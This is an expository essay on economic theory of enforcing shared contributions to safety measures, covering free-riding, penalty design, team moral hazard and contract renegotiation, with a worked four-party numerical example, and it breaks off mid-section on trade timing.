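# Enforcing cost-sharing in multi-party safety agreements when penalties can be renegotiated

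## Shared safety costs, free-riding and renegotiation

In a multi-party safety agreement, several parties share the cost of a measure that protects all of them. The parties may be companies, governments or research laboratories, and the measure may be an inspection programme, a monitoring system or research whose results everyone can use. Under the Bangladesh Accord of 2013, for example, clothing brands paid for safety inspections at their suppliers' factories. A party's contribution is what it pays or does towards the shared cost, and a party defaults if it fails to make an agreed contribution. To discourage default, the parties can attach a penalty to it, which here means any resulting loss, whether the money goes to the other parties, to an outsider or to no one.

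The parties who wrote the penalty can usually also renegotiate it, meaning that they can all agree to change the terms after signing. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) observe in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts do not typically interfere when everyone bound by a contract agrees to replace it with a new one. After a default, enforcing the penalty may benefit nobody in the group, and all of them may prefer to soften or cancel it. A party that foresees this has much less to fear from defaulting.

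### Why shared protection invites free-riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this concept to artificial intelligence: a developer bears the cost of its own safety measures, while much of the benefit goes to others, who can enjoy it without paying. Benefiting from protection without paying one's share is called free-riding. When many parties do it, the group spends less on safety than its members would like.

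Not every safety measure fits this description. If the group can withhold the protection from a party that has not paid, exclusion can largely replace a penalty. Some parties also gain so much from the protection that they would pay for it whatever the others did. Blomquist and colleagues call such actors a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term, and suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety in this way. The hard case is the remaining one, where a contribution costs less than it is worth to the group but more than it is worth to the party making it.

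### The four-party example

In an example with invented numbers, four parties each decide whether to contribute. Each contribution costs the contributor 10 and gives every party, including the contributor, a benefit of 4, for a total benefit of 16. If all four contribute, each receives 16 and pays 10, for a net gain of 6, compared with 0 if none contributes.

| Number of other parties contributing | Result for a party that contributes | Result for a party that defaults |
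|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |

Defaulting is better by 6 in every row, because a party that withholds its contribution saves 10 and gives up only its own benefit of 4. A lone defaulter ends with 12 instead of 6. The other three each end with 2 instead of 6, so together they lose 12, twice what the defaulter gains.

*Refundable Deposits* (2026) gives the general form of this game. Each of n players puts one unit or nothing into a common pot, the pot is multiplied by a factor λ, and all n players share the result equally. A contributor therefore gets back λ/n of its unit. The group gains from each contribution if λ is greater than 1, but the contributor loses if λ is less than n. In the example, n is 4 and λ is 1.6, so a contributor recovers 40 per cent of what it puts in. The prisoner's dilemma is a special case of this game.

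People are often more generous than this arithmetic implies. *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (2020) cites 1981 experiments by Marwell and Ames in which the free-riding prediction generally failed, though it fitted economics graduate students much better than the general public. The prediction is probably a better guide to firms and governments weighing large sums than to laboratory volunteers, but this is an assumption.

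The first best is the outcome with the largest total gain. Here, all four parties contribute and the total is 24. The second best is the best outcome the parties can reach given the limits on enforcement. Suppose the heaviest enforceable penalty is 3, which is too small to offset the 6 that a party gains by defaulting. If the parties can scale the measure down by half, however, a contribution costs 5 and brings each party 2, so defaulting gains only 3 and the penalty is just enough to offset it. Each party then ends with 3, for a total of 12, compared with 24 at the first best and 0 if nobody contributes.

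### Why signing does not remove the temptation

An agreement does not by itself change the figures in the table. A signatory that has promised to pay 10 still saves 6 by not paying, unless something it values depends on keeping the promise.

Parties may also be tempted to free-ride earlier, when they decide whether to sign. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, compares joining an environmental agreement to contributing to a public good, since members accept restrictions that also benefit countries outside. In his model, a country acting alone invests a certain amount in green technology, a member of a coalition of m countries invests m times that amount, and the first best among n countries is n times that amount. Outsiders still invest only the lowest amount and benefit from the members' efforts. When the agreement can fix investments as well as emissions, very few countries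 choose to join.

The four-party example has the same feature. If three parties sign and contribute, the fourth gets 12 by staying out, the same as it would get by signing and defaulting. The signatories might respond by making the agreement void unless all four sign, so that a refusal leaves everybody with 0. But if one party refuses, the other three would each get 2 by going ahead without it, so they will be tempted to drop the condition. The analysis below sets this problem aside and assumes that all four have signed.

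The order of events then matters a great deal:

1. The parties sign an agreement that sets the contributions and the penalty.
2. Each party contributes or defaults.
3. The parties observe what the others have done.
4. The parties may renegotiate. New terms replace the old ones only if all four accept them.
5. An enforcer, such as a court or an arbitrator, applies the penalty in whatever form it then has.

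Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, study a similar sequence in which one party hires another to make an effort. The hiring party never sees that effort, whereas the four parties here see each other's contributions. In both settings, the chance to renegotiate comes after the decision that the penalty was meant to influence and before the penalty is imposed. Allowing several rounds of bargaining at that point would not change much. Attar and colleagues note that, in their model, with any finite number of rounds, all the bargaining would take place in the last one.

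### Threats that everyone will want to cancel

Dewatripont and Maskin illustrate the problem with a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the studying is over, and both teacher and pupils would rather cancel the test. Pupils who expect this have little reason to study. The same logic applies to penalties for default, even though a defaulter, unlike the pupils, has not done what was wanted. In both cases, the threat was useful only for its effect on a decision that nobody can now reverse.

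Suppose the four parties agree that any default will end the safety programme, leaving no one protected. If this penalty is enforced, a defaulter gets 0 instead of the 6 it gets by contributing, so it should contribute. But suppose one party defaults after the other three have spent 10 each. Ending the programme would leave the defaulter with 0 and the others with −10 each. If all four agree to keep it running, the defaulter gets 12 and the others get 2 each. Every party gains 12 from continuing, so all of them have reason to sign the change. The contributors could demand a payment for their consent, but it is hard for them to hold out because each has as much to lose from a refusal as the defaulter has. If they settle for no payment, a party gets 12 by defaulting and 6 by contributing, the same as it would under an agreement with no penalty.

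A penalty that falls only on the defaulter is harder to undo, but it can still be renegotiated away. If the defaulter must pay a fine of 8 that nobody receives, default leaves it with 12 − 8 = 4, less than the 6 it gets by contributing. But the defaulter can offer each of the others 1 to cancel the fine. They would then have 3 instead of 2, the defaulter would have 9 instead of 4, and default would again be worthwhile. The threat would still work if the others held out for more than 6 between them, because the defaulter would then end up with less than it gets by contributing. Deterrence therefore depends on how much the others demand to cancel the fine. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992) make the general point cautiously in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, writing that parties who anticipate renegotiation will "not necessarily be deterred" by a wasteful outcome.

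The same thing happens in lending. In another model that Dewatripont and Maskin describe, a bad project needs a dollar in each of two periods and returns between one and two dollars at the end. Suppose it returns $1.50. A lender who knew this at the outset would refuse, since the project costs $2. But once the first dollar is spent, a second dollar brings back $1.50, so the lender pays it, as the borrower could foresee from the start.

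Attar and colleagues report that courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid any change to the penalty. They quote Justice Cardozo in a 1919 New York case: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." Since the parties cannot rely on such a clause, they need renegotiation-proof terms, meaning terms that they would never all agree to replace, even after a default.

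### When changing the terms is useful

Some changes to an agreement leave everyone better off without weakening any incentive. Suppose that after signing, but before anyone has contributed, one party's cost rises from 10 to 18. Its contribution would still create total benefits of only 16, so the group is better off without that contribution. If the party is released from its promise, it saves 18 and loses its own benefit of 4, for a net gain of 14. The other three lose 12 in total, so the party can pay them 13 for the release and leave all four better off.

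If the cost is still 10, no such bargain exists, because release would be worth 6 to the party asking for it and the others would lose 12. After a default, however, the others have already lost their 12, and only the penalty is left to bargain over. This suggests a rough test: a change is probably useful if all parties would have accepted it before the contributions fell due. A change that becomes acceptable only because somebody has already defaulted is harmful, since the prospect of it encourages the default.

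Renegotiation can make a contract work less well even when new information has arrived and both sides gain from the change, as an example from Dewatripont and Maskin shows. A firm insures itself against a fall in profitability that its insurer cannot see. To stop the firm from pretending to be in trouble, the contract requires it to employ fewer workers than would be efficient whenever it claims the larger insurance payment. The insurer can then infer the firm's profitability from its employment in the first period. At that point both would gain by raising employment in the second period. Because the firm expects them to do so, it has less to lose by pretending to be in trouble, and the original contract is less effective at preventing this.

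Their general argument is that when a contract can cover every relevant contingency, the chance to renegotiate can never help, because the parties could have written any beneficial change into the original contract. Real agreements do not cover every contingency. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, start from the observation that parties often cannot describe future circumstances precisely enough for a court to establish later which of them occurred. A safety agreement meant to last for years, while costs and risks change, is likely to be incomplete in this way, and banning all changes would lock the parties into contributions that no longer make sense.

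If hardship excuses a party for free, every party has a reason to claim it. Charging for release can sometimes separate parties whose costs have risen from those whose costs have not. If a party can leave by paying the others 12, one whose cost has risen from 10 to 18 will pay, since release is worth 14 to it, but one whose cost is still 10 will not, since release is worth only 6.

### Three questions about any penalty

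A fact is observable if the parties know it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an enforcer. Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit this distinction to Grossman and Hart in 1986. The four parties may know which of them defaulted but be unable to prove it in court. If the enforcer can establish only that three contributions arrived instead of four, it cannot fine the defaulter, and the parties may have to consider a group penalty, which applies to all of them when the total is short.

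Penalties paid within the group must sum to zero, a requirement known as budget balance. This is a serious obstacle when only the total is verifiable. Each of the four parties must expect to lose at least 6 if a contribution is missing, so at least 24 has to leave the group. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, saw a role here for an outsider who administers incentives that do not balance the budget. Such an outsider, who receives the penalties, is called a budget breaker. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof that no budget-balanced rule for sharing a team's output can sustain the efficient level of effort when only the output is visible, and shows that many rules can if the team is willing to throw money away. But the parties will later want to save that money. A fine that the defaulter pays to the other parties requires proof of who defaulted, but it is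 harder to renegotiate away because cancelling it would take money from people whose consent is necessary. Baliga and Sjöström, in *Contracting with Third Parties*, argue that renegotiation is not an issue for such a fine because it is only a transfer from one person to another.

To deter themselves from changing the terms, the parties could promise to pay an outsider a large sum if they ever renegotiate. Dewatripont and Maskin object that the parties can bribe the outsider to allow the change, and will want to whenever the original terms are wasteful, so the device works only if the outsider can't be bribed. Such a bribe is a side contract, a separate and usually secret deal among some of those the main agreement binds. If no outsider is available, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep to it.

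## Theory: penalties that cannot be changed

A penalty that nobody can cancel may still fail to deter default because it is too small or depends on facts that the enforcer cannot establish. To isolate these problems, we assume for now that the terms are final once the parties sign and that the enforcer always applies them.

### When the enforcer can identify the defaulter

When there are only two parties and a default can be proved, the main question is how large the penalty should be. Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, answers this for a prisoner's dilemma in which the parties set their own penalties. Each party first offers to pay the other a fixed sum if it defaults while the other contributes. Both then see the offers and decide whether to contribute, and an enforcer collects any payment due. If both default, neither owes anything, because neither can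 reasonably accuse the other.

Let T be a party's result if it defaults alone, R its result if both contribute, P its result if both default, and S its result if it contributes alone. Party i gains Gᵢ = Tᵢ − Rᵢ by defaulting alone. If the other party defaults, party i loses Lᵢ = Pᵢ − Sᵢ by contributing instead of defaulting too. Qin proves that penalties H₁ and H₂ can induce both parties to contribute if and only if, for each party i and its partner j:

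1. Gᵢ ≤ Hᵢ ≤ Rⱼ − Sⱼ; and
2. if Lᵢ < Gⱼ, then Lⱼ ≤ Hᵢ ≤ Gᵢ.

Under condition 1, a party's penalty must be at least as large as its own gain from default and no larger than the loss its default causes the other party. In Qin's numerical example, party 1 gets 11 if both contribute, 13 if it defaults alone, 8 if both default and 2 if it contributes alone. Party 2 gets 9, 11, 7 and 0 in the same four cases. Each party gains 2 by defaulting alone and loses 9 if the other defaults alone, so each penalty must be between 2 and 9.

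The penalty has a lower limit because a smaller one would leave default profitable. It has an upper limit because too large a penalty makes the other party want the default. Suppose party 1 offers to pay 10 if it defaults. If it then defaults alone, party 2 ends with 10 instead of the 9 it gets when both contribute, so party 2 would like party 1 to default. Party 2 can make this more likely by offering no penalty of its own. Party 1 then has reason to fear that party 2 will default, and may default itself to avoid contributing alone.

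An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. With penalties of 10 and 0, the only equilibrium has both parties choosing at random, with party 1 contributing with probability 3/5 and party 2 with probability 3/7. Party 2 gets 9.4 on average, so it gains by offering nothing. Party 1 gets about 5.9 instead of 11.

This upper limit depends on the parties' freedom to choose their own penalties. If a signed agreement already fixes both penalties at 10, each party still does best to contribute when the other does. But letting a party profit from another's default is probably unwise, because that party then has a reason to obstruct the other's contribution.

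Condition 2 guards against a different manoeuvre. Suppose party 1 would lose only 1 by contributing alone, while party 2 would gain 3 by defaulting alone. Party 2 could offer to pay a penalty of 2 if it defaults, which would compensate party 1 for contributing alone but would not deter party 2. If party 1's own penalty is larger than its gain from default, party 1 will contribute whatever happens, so party 2 can default, pay 2 and still gain 1. If party 1's penalty exactly equals its gain, party 1 is still willing to respond to such an offer by defaulting. In the four-party example, a party gains 6 by defaulting alone and loses 6 by contributing alone, so this problem does not arise.

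The permitted range is narrower if a defaulter must pay even when both parties default. Qin shows that Hᵢ must then lie between Gᵢ and the smaller of Lᵢ and Rⱼ − Pⱼ. With the same payoffs as before, party 1's penalty must be exactly 2 and party 2's must lie between 2 and 3. If party 1 offered 4, for example, party 2 could offer nothing, let both default, and end with 7 + 4 = 11, more than the 9 it gets by keeping to the agreement.

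Qin relates condition 1 to two measures of damages in contract law. Its lower limit equals disgorgement, which takes away the defaulter's gain, and its upper limit equals expectation damages, which put the victim where it would have been without the default. Qin presents the theorem as support for penalty clauses, which common-law courts refuse to enforce. This claim seems too strong, since the theorem never requires a penalty above the victim's actual loss.

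### A fine in the four-party example

Qin's proof covers only two parties, but the same two limits are easy to calculate for the four-party example. Suppose a defaulter pays a fine F, which the other three share equally, whether or not they also defaulted. If only one party defaults, it ends with 12 − F and each of the others ends with 2 + F/3.

| Fine | Result for the defaulter | Result for each of the others |
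|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 15 | −3 | 7 |

Each party gets 6 if everybody contributes. A fine below 6 therefore leaves defaulting profitable, and a fine above 12 makes the other parties better off than if nobody had defaulted. To avoid both problems, the fine must be between 6 and 12. At exactly 6, a party is indifferent between contributing and defaulting, so a practical agreement would set the fine somewhat higher.

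Another advantage of equal division is that a party's share of the others' fines does not depend on its own choice. Defaulting therefore always saves it 6 and costs it the fine. With a fine of 9, contributing is better by 3 however many of the others default, so all four parties should contribute and none should pay a fine.

### When only the total is verifiable

If the enforcer can count the contributions but cannot tell who made them, no budget-balanced rule can sustain efficient effort. Holmstrom proved this for a team whose members choose their efforts privately and share what they produce.

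Border's version of the proof begins with every member working efficiently. One member then cuts its effort just enough to reduce output by a small amount, ε. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs about as much as it produces, so the member saves about ε. To deter this, the rule must reduce the member's share by at least that much. But nobody can tell which member cut its effort, so the rule must reduce all n members' shares by about ε each, or nε in total. A rule that always distributes the whole output can reduce the shares by only ε in total, the amount by which output fell, which is too little whenever the team has more than one member. Border also shows that the problem remains even if the rule allows sudden jumps in the members' shares.

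The four-party example has a shorter proof. Let tᵢ(4) be the payment that party i receives when all four contributions arrive, and tᵢ(3) the payment it receives when only three do. A negative number means that the party pays. If the other three contribute, party i gets 6 + tᵢ(4) by contributing and 12 + tᵢ(3) by defaulting. It will contribute only if

tᵢ(4) − tᵢ(3) ≥ 6.

The same must hold for all four parties, because any of them could be the defaulter. Adding the four inequalities gives

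[t₁(4) + t₂(4) + t₃(4) + t₄(4)] − [t₁(3) + t₂(3) + t₃(3) + t₄(3)] ≥ 24.

Under budget balance, both sums in brackets are zero. The left side is therefore 0, which is less than 24, so no balanced set of payments can deter all four parties.

Payments within the group can only move the temptation to default from one party to another. If two parties each pay 6 after a shortfall and the other two each receive 6, the first two no longer gain by defaulting, but the recipients now gain 12 instead of 6.

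### Group penalties

The parties can solve this problem if money can leave the group. Suppose every party must pay 7 to an outsider, or destroy 7, whenever fewer than four parties contribute. A lone defaulter then ends with 12 − 7 = 5, less than the 6 it gets by contributing. All four parties can now contribute in equilibrium, which yields the first-best total of 24, and nobody pays the penalty.

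The threatened penalty is harsh on parties that keep their promises. If one party defaults, each of the three contributors ends with 2 − 7 = −5 and the group loses 28 in total, so all four parties would rather cancel the penalty.

A group penalty that the parties cannot cancel may still fail if they do not trust each other. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, observes that the efficient outcome need not be the only equilibrium, because a member that expects somebody else to shirk may also stop making the efficient effort. In the example, a party that expects exactly one of the others to default expects to owe 7 whatever it does. It would get 2 − 7 = −5 by contributing and 8 − 7 = 1 by defaulting. If all four parties reason this way, each ends with −7, which is worse than no agreement.

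The parties can remove this second equilibrium by making the penalty grow with the shortfall. If every party must pay 7 for each missing contribution, a party that defaults saves 6 but owes 7 more, so contributing is the better choice whatever the others do. But the threatened payments become very large. If all four parties defaulted, each would owe 28, and some might be unable to pay.

Mistaken penalties are another cost. They do not arise in Rasmusen's version of the model because output there depends only on effort. If the enforcer wrongly reports a shortfall 5 per cent of the time, a flat group penalty of 7 costs each party 0.35 on average, or 1.4 for the group. This is small compared with a total gain of 24, but would be much higher for a safety measure whose results depend heavily on luck.

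### Partial information about who defaulted

Holmstrom's result applies when only the total can be verified. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a budget-balanced rule can produce efficient effort if the contract can refer to a ranking of the members' efforts, even if it cannot refer to the efforts themselves.

In the four-party example, the fine needed to deter default depends on how accurate such information is. Suppose that after a shortfall an inspector names one party as the likely defaulter. That party pays a fine F, and the other three share it equally. If the inspector is always right, a fine of 6 is enough. If the inspector is right only half the time, the true defaulter pays F half the time and receives F/3 the other half. Its average loss is then F/3, which must be at least 6, so the fine must be at least 18.

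More generally, if the inspector is right with probability q and otherwise names each of the other three with equal probability, a lone defaulter's average loss is F(4q − 1)/3. The fine must therefore be at least 18/(4q − 1). If the inspector guesses at random, q is 1/4 and no fine is large enough. Any q above 1/4 is enough in principle, but only if the parties can afford the fine and care only about their average results.

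If the parties dislike risk, random punishment can enforce cost-sharing even when no one knows who is at fault. Rasmusen shows that Holmstrom's impossibility result depends on members valuing each additional unit of money equally. He considers two random punishments that keep all the money within the team. Under a "scapegoat" contract, one randomly chosen member pays and the others benefit. Under a "massacre" contract, every member pays except one, chosen at random, who receives everything.

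For example, suppose that no party to the four-party agreement can pay more than 20. After a shortfall, the scapegoat would pay 20 and the other three would receive about 6.67 each. In a massacre, three parties would pay 20 each and the fourth would receive 60. Each party's average payment is zero under both schemes, so a party that cares only about averages has no reason to fear either. A risk-averse party would fear both, but especially the massacre, because its possible results are further apart.

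Rasmusen proves that some contract of this kind achieves efficient effort if the members are sufficiently risk-averse or can lose enough money. He also proves that the massacre works whenever any other budget-balanced contract would. Such lotteries are probably less useful for safety agreements than for small teams, because large companies and governments can absorb moderate losses and would find it hard to justify a random punishment to their shareholders or voters.

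### Losing contracts

In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) returns to penalties on individual defaulters, for games with any number of players. Under a losing contract, each party promises to give up part of its own payoff if it defaults, and no other party receives the forfeited amount.

Fligler illustrates the idea with two suspects. Each serves one year if neither confesses and five years if both do. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Before the interrogation, they agree that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. If the other suspect stays silent, confessing now leads to six years and staying silent leads to one. If the other confesses, confessing leads to eleven years and staying silent leads to ten. Each suspect therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does.

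The promised loss must exceed the most a party could gain by defaulting, whatever the others do. If the parties can choose between several levels of contribution, the loss rises as the contribution falls. In the four-party example, the gain from default is always 6. Fligler's convention adds one unit, giving a loss of 7.

His main theorem also covers parties that default together. It applies to games that remain prisoner's dilemmas for any group of two or more players when the other players' choices are fixed. In such games, suitable losing contracts make full contribution the only equilibrium. This equilibrium is also strong, meaning that no coalition can increase its combined payoff by changing its members' choices, even if the members can pay each other.

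The theorem does not cover the four-party example, because Fligler requires the multiplier on contributions in a public goods game to be greater than half the number of players. Here the multiplier is 1.6 and half the number of players is 2. Two parties that contribute spend 20 between them and get back only 16, so as a pair they would rather both default.

Direct calculation shows that a loss of 7 is still enough. Each default saves a coalition 10 and reduces each coalition member's benefits by 4.

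| Parties in the coalition | Change in its total per default, with no penalty | Change with a loss of 7 per default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −5 |
| 3 | −2 | −9 |
| 4 | −6 | −13 |

Without a penalty, a single party or a pair can gain by defaulting. With the losing contract, no coalition can.

A fine paid to the other parties may not give this protection, because some of it can stay within the coalition. If the whole fine goes to one named party, that party can agree in a side contract to return it to the defaulter. Whatever the size of the fine, the two then have 12 + 2 = 14 between them, compared with 12 if everyone contributes. If the other three parties share the fine equally, a coalition of the defaulter and one partner keeps only a third of it. With a fine of 9, they have 3 + 5 = 8 between them, so the side contract leaves them worse off than if everyone contributes.

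Dividing a penalty equally among the other players does not always prevent default. In one of Fligler's examples, three players get 7, 7 and 11 if they all contribute. If the first defaults, they get 16, 5 and 3. A penalty of 10, shared equally between the second and third players, makes these 6, 10 and 8. The second player can then pay the first 2 to default, which leaves each of them with 8 instead of 7, while the third gets 8 instead of 11. This is possible because the second player receives 5 for a loss of only 2. If the penalty compensated the second and third players for their actual losses of 2 and 8, neither of them could gain by paying the first to default.

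Rewards for contributing have a different drawback. The parties must pay them when everyone keeps the agreement, whereas they pay penalties only if someone defaults. Fligler describes a game in which two players get 7 and 5 if both contribute. To make contributing worthwhile for the other player, the first must offer a reward of more than 4 and the second more than 2. If the second offers 3 and both contribute, the first ends with less than 6 instead of 7.

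Fligler concludes that losing contracts are more effective in every way than contracts based on payments between the players. The four-party example does not support a claim this broad, because an equally shared fine of 9 also makes contributing the best choice and withstands every coalition. Losing contracts have a clearer advantage when it is hard to agree on how to divide a fine.

They can also be harsh on a party that becomes unable to contribute, for example because of a budget cut or a new regulation. Fligler proposes limiting the penalty so that it never leaves a party worse off than if everyone had defaulted without a contract. In the four-party example, a party that defaults when only one other contributes gets 4 before any penalty. The limit would reduce its penalty from 7 to 4, leaving it with 0. Contributing would have given it −2, so a party that expects only one other to contribute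 will again default. Full contribution is still an equilibrium, but default by all four is also one.

Besides withholding the money from the defaulter, the enforcer of a losing contract must be able to prove who defaulted, because each party's loss depends on its own choice. Fligler adds that an outside agent must collect what the defaulter gives up, or at least make sure it is destroyed and no other player keeps it. The agent must also resist bribes, and the loss must be irrevocable.

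## Theory: penalties the parties can renegotiate

If the four parties can change the penalty after a default but before the enforcer applies it, the written penalty matters only as the starting point for their bargaining.

The calculations below assume that the parties divide equally whatever they save by changing the terms. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for predicting how people share a gain, gives this result when the parties have equal bargaining power and care only about their average payoffs.

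### Three penalties of 7

Suppose the enforcer can take at most 7 from any party. A party gains 6 by defaulting, so a penalty of 7 would be enough if nobody could change it. If the parties can renegotiate, whether the penalty is still enough depends on who pays and where the money goes.

If the enforcer can prove who defaulted, the agreement can make the defaulter pay the fine to the other three parties. The four then have 18 in total with or without the fine, so they will not all agree to cancel it, and a fine of 6 is still enough to deter default.

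Suppose instead that the defaulter must pay a fine F that nobody receives. Enforcing it would reduce the group's total to 18 − F. Cancelling it saves F, which the four parties split equally, so the defaulter in effect pays each of the other three F/4 for their consent. The defaulter ends with 12 − 3F/4, and the fine must be at least 8 to bring this down to 6. A fine of 7 leaves it with 6.75, so defaulting is still profitable. Fligler's losing contract for this example also had a loss of 7, which deters default only because he requires the loss to be irrevocable.

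If the enforcer cannot prove who defaulted, the parties may use a group penalty, under which each of them loses 7 after a shortfall. Cancelling the penalty saves 28 in total, and each party's share of that saving is 7, the same amount it was about to lose. The defaulter therefore again ends up with 12 and the others with 2 each. A larger group penalty does not help, because each party's share of the saving grows by as much as its penalty.

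| Penalty | Defaulter's result if enforced | Total saved by cancelling | Defaulter's result after bargaining | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 7 paid to the other parties | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Fine of 7 that nobody receives | 5 | 7 | 6.75 | 8 |
| Group penalty of 7 each that nobody receives | 5 | 28 | 12 | None |

Renegotiation therefore does the most harm when the parties cannot prove who defaulted or when the size of the penalty is capped. If there is no cap, they can have the defaulter pay the fine to the other parties, or raise the fine to 8 if the money is to be destroyed, but both remedies require proof of who defaulted.

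The group penalty fails because it depends on taking money out of the group, and the parties can renegotiate to keep that money. Their payments then balance again, and Holmström showed that balanced payments cannot deter everyone. Buzard and Watson (2010), in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Hold Up*, include the same effect in their model of a buyer and a seller, where payments must balance because the two can renegotiate one last time before enforcement.

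Imperfect evidence of who defaulted is much better than none. If an inspector names a likely defaulter, who then pays the other three parties, the fine only moves money between them, and parties that care about average payoffs have no shared reason to cancel it. The cap on the fine still matters, because with a cap of 7 the inspector has to be right about 89 per cent of the time.

The parties might not divide the saving equally. If the defaulter keeps a fraction s of the group's saving, a fine of F that would otherwise be destroyed costs it (1 − s)F. A defaulter that can make the others a final offer keeps nearly all of the saving, so no fine deters it. If the others insist on the whole saving, a fine of 6 is enough. If fines are capped at 7, they deter default only when the defaulter keeps no more than a seventh of the saving.

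Maskin and Moore (1999) state the assumptions behind this kind of analysis in *Implementation and Renegotiation*: the parties can predict how they will renegotiate, the result wastes nothing, and nobody has to accept terms worse than the original ones. They point out that penalties may work better if bargaining is wasteful or uncertain. Suppose talks to cancel a group penalty of 12 each break down half the time. A defaulter then gets 12 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 6, and no longer gains by defaulting. But whenever the talks fail, the three contributors also lose 12 each, so relying on breakdowns to deter default would risk large losses for them.

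### When the parties know more than they can prove

Maskin and Moore ask what a contract can achieve when the parties know something the enforcer does not and will renegotiate any wasteful outcome. Their main example has a buyer and a seller. In a version with invented numbers, the seller can spend 7 to raise the value of a good to the buyer from 10 to 20. Both see whether she has done so, but neither can prove it.

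The seller will not invest under an obvious contract that sets a price just below 20 and lets the buyer refuse delivery. The price is meant to make him accept only a good worth 20, but he can refuse even that good and then bargain over it again. An equal split then gives a price of 10 if the seller invested and 5 if she did not, so investing brings her only 5 more and costs her 7.

Maskin and Moore prove that if both parties are indifferent to risk, no other contract does better. Suppose the contract requires both of them to report whether the seller invested, and they disagree: she says yes and he says no. The enforcer cannot tell who is lying, so the contract must prescribe the same outcome in either case. This outcome has two jobs:

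1. It must make the buyer pay enough to stop him from denying a real investment.
2. It must give the seller little enough to stop her from claiming a false one.

If the prescribed outcome is no trade, the buyer and seller will renegotiate and trade anyway, at a price that is 5 higher if the seller invested. If the prescribed outcome is trade at a fixed price, her investment does not change the price. The contract can therefore reward her by at most 5, which is half of what her investment is worth to the buyer, or "fifty cents of every dollar" in Maskin and Moore's words.

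The prospects are better with three or more parties, because the others' matching reports expose anyone who lies alone. In the four-party agreement, each party could name a defaulter after a shortfall, and any party named by at least three would pay a fine of 9, split among the others. If the defaulter denies everything and the other three name it, each of the three receives 3. If one of them stayed silent, there would be too few reports to impose the fine and that party would lose its 3, so each has reason to tell the truth.

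A false accusation can work equally well. If the defaulter and two contributors name the third contributor, each accuser receives 3, and again none of them gains by changing its report alone. A better voting rule probably cannot remove this problem. Maskin and Moore explain that a contract can guarantee different outcomes in two situations only if somebody's preferences differ between them. Once the contributions are in the past, every party wants more money, whoever defaulted. Voting is a weak substitute for evidence, though it might still work among parties that dislike lying or care about their reputations.

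### Contributions that mainly benefit others

Economists call the seller's difficulty the hold-up problem. She has to invest before the final bargain, and the buyer can then claim part of the return. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, find that the severity of the problem depends on who benefits from the investment. A "selfish" investment benefits the investor, for example by reducing the seller's own costs, while a "cooperative" one benefits the partner, for example by making the good more valuable to the buyer. They conclude that when investments are cooperative and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, the parties do no better with a contract than without one.

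In the example above, the buyer and seller would split the value of the good equally even without a contract, and investing would raise the seller's price by 5. The best possible contract also gives her 5.

A safety contribution is largely cooperative, since 12 of the 16 it produces goes to other parties. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, describes Hausch and Che's result as applying to purely cooperative investments, whereas here the contributor keeps 4. More importantly, the parties may be able to prove that a contribution was missing. They can then use fines paid to one another, which work regardless of who benefits from the contribution. Hausch and Che's warning is more relevant to things that are hard to prove, such as how carefully a laboratory tests its systems. The warning may also be too pessimistic about behaviour, since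 Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, found that option contracts increased cooperative investment in an experiment with 490 participants.

Selfish investments are easier to protect. Suppose the seller can spend 7 to reduce her own production costs by 10. If she has already agreed to deliver at a fixed price, she keeps the whole saving, so she will invest. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) study fixed-price contracts that the parties sign before investing and usually want to renegotiate later, when they learn what the trade is worth. They compare two legal remedies. Under expectation damages, a party can break the contract by compensating the other for the profit it would have made from performance. Under specific performance, either party can require the other to carry out the contract. Buzard and Watson cite this work as a case where simple contracts achieve the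 efficient outcome. In a safety agreement, the closest parallel is the part of a contribution that reduces the contributor's own risks or costs.

#### Designing the bargaining

Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, are more optimistic because they let the contract shape the renegotiation. It sets what happens if talks fail and gives one party all the bargaining power. According to Aghion and colleagues, fairly ordinary clauses can do this. A specific-performance clause can fix the outcome if the parties do not agree, and a penalty for delay can press one side to settle. A deposit refundable without interest has the same effect as a delay penalty, because its owner loses interest while talks continue.

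In the four-party example, such clauses could keep a destroyed fine of 7 effective. If the contributors had all the bargaining power, the defaulter would keep none of the saving and end with 5. But the enforcer would have to know who defaulted to favour the contributors.

With a group penalty, the agreement would have to specify in advance which party has the power to make the others a final offer. Suppose it is party 4. If party 1, 2 or 3 defaults, party 4 can charge all three of them 7 each for its consent to cancel the penalty. The defaulter loses 7, so parties 1, 2 and 3 have reason to contribute. But party 4 could also charge them a total of 21 after its own default, and it would end with 33 instead of 6.

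Maskin and Moore also object that Aghion and colleagues do not consider what happens if the parties abandon the contract. If all four parties can replace the contract, they can also replace its bargaining rules.

#### The timing and technology of trade

In the buyer–seller example, the buyer profits from refusing a good he intends to buy, which is possible only if he gets another chance to buy it. Suppose instead that there is a single delivery date and a refusal is final. The contract price is 19, and the parties can renegotiate before delivery but not afterwards.

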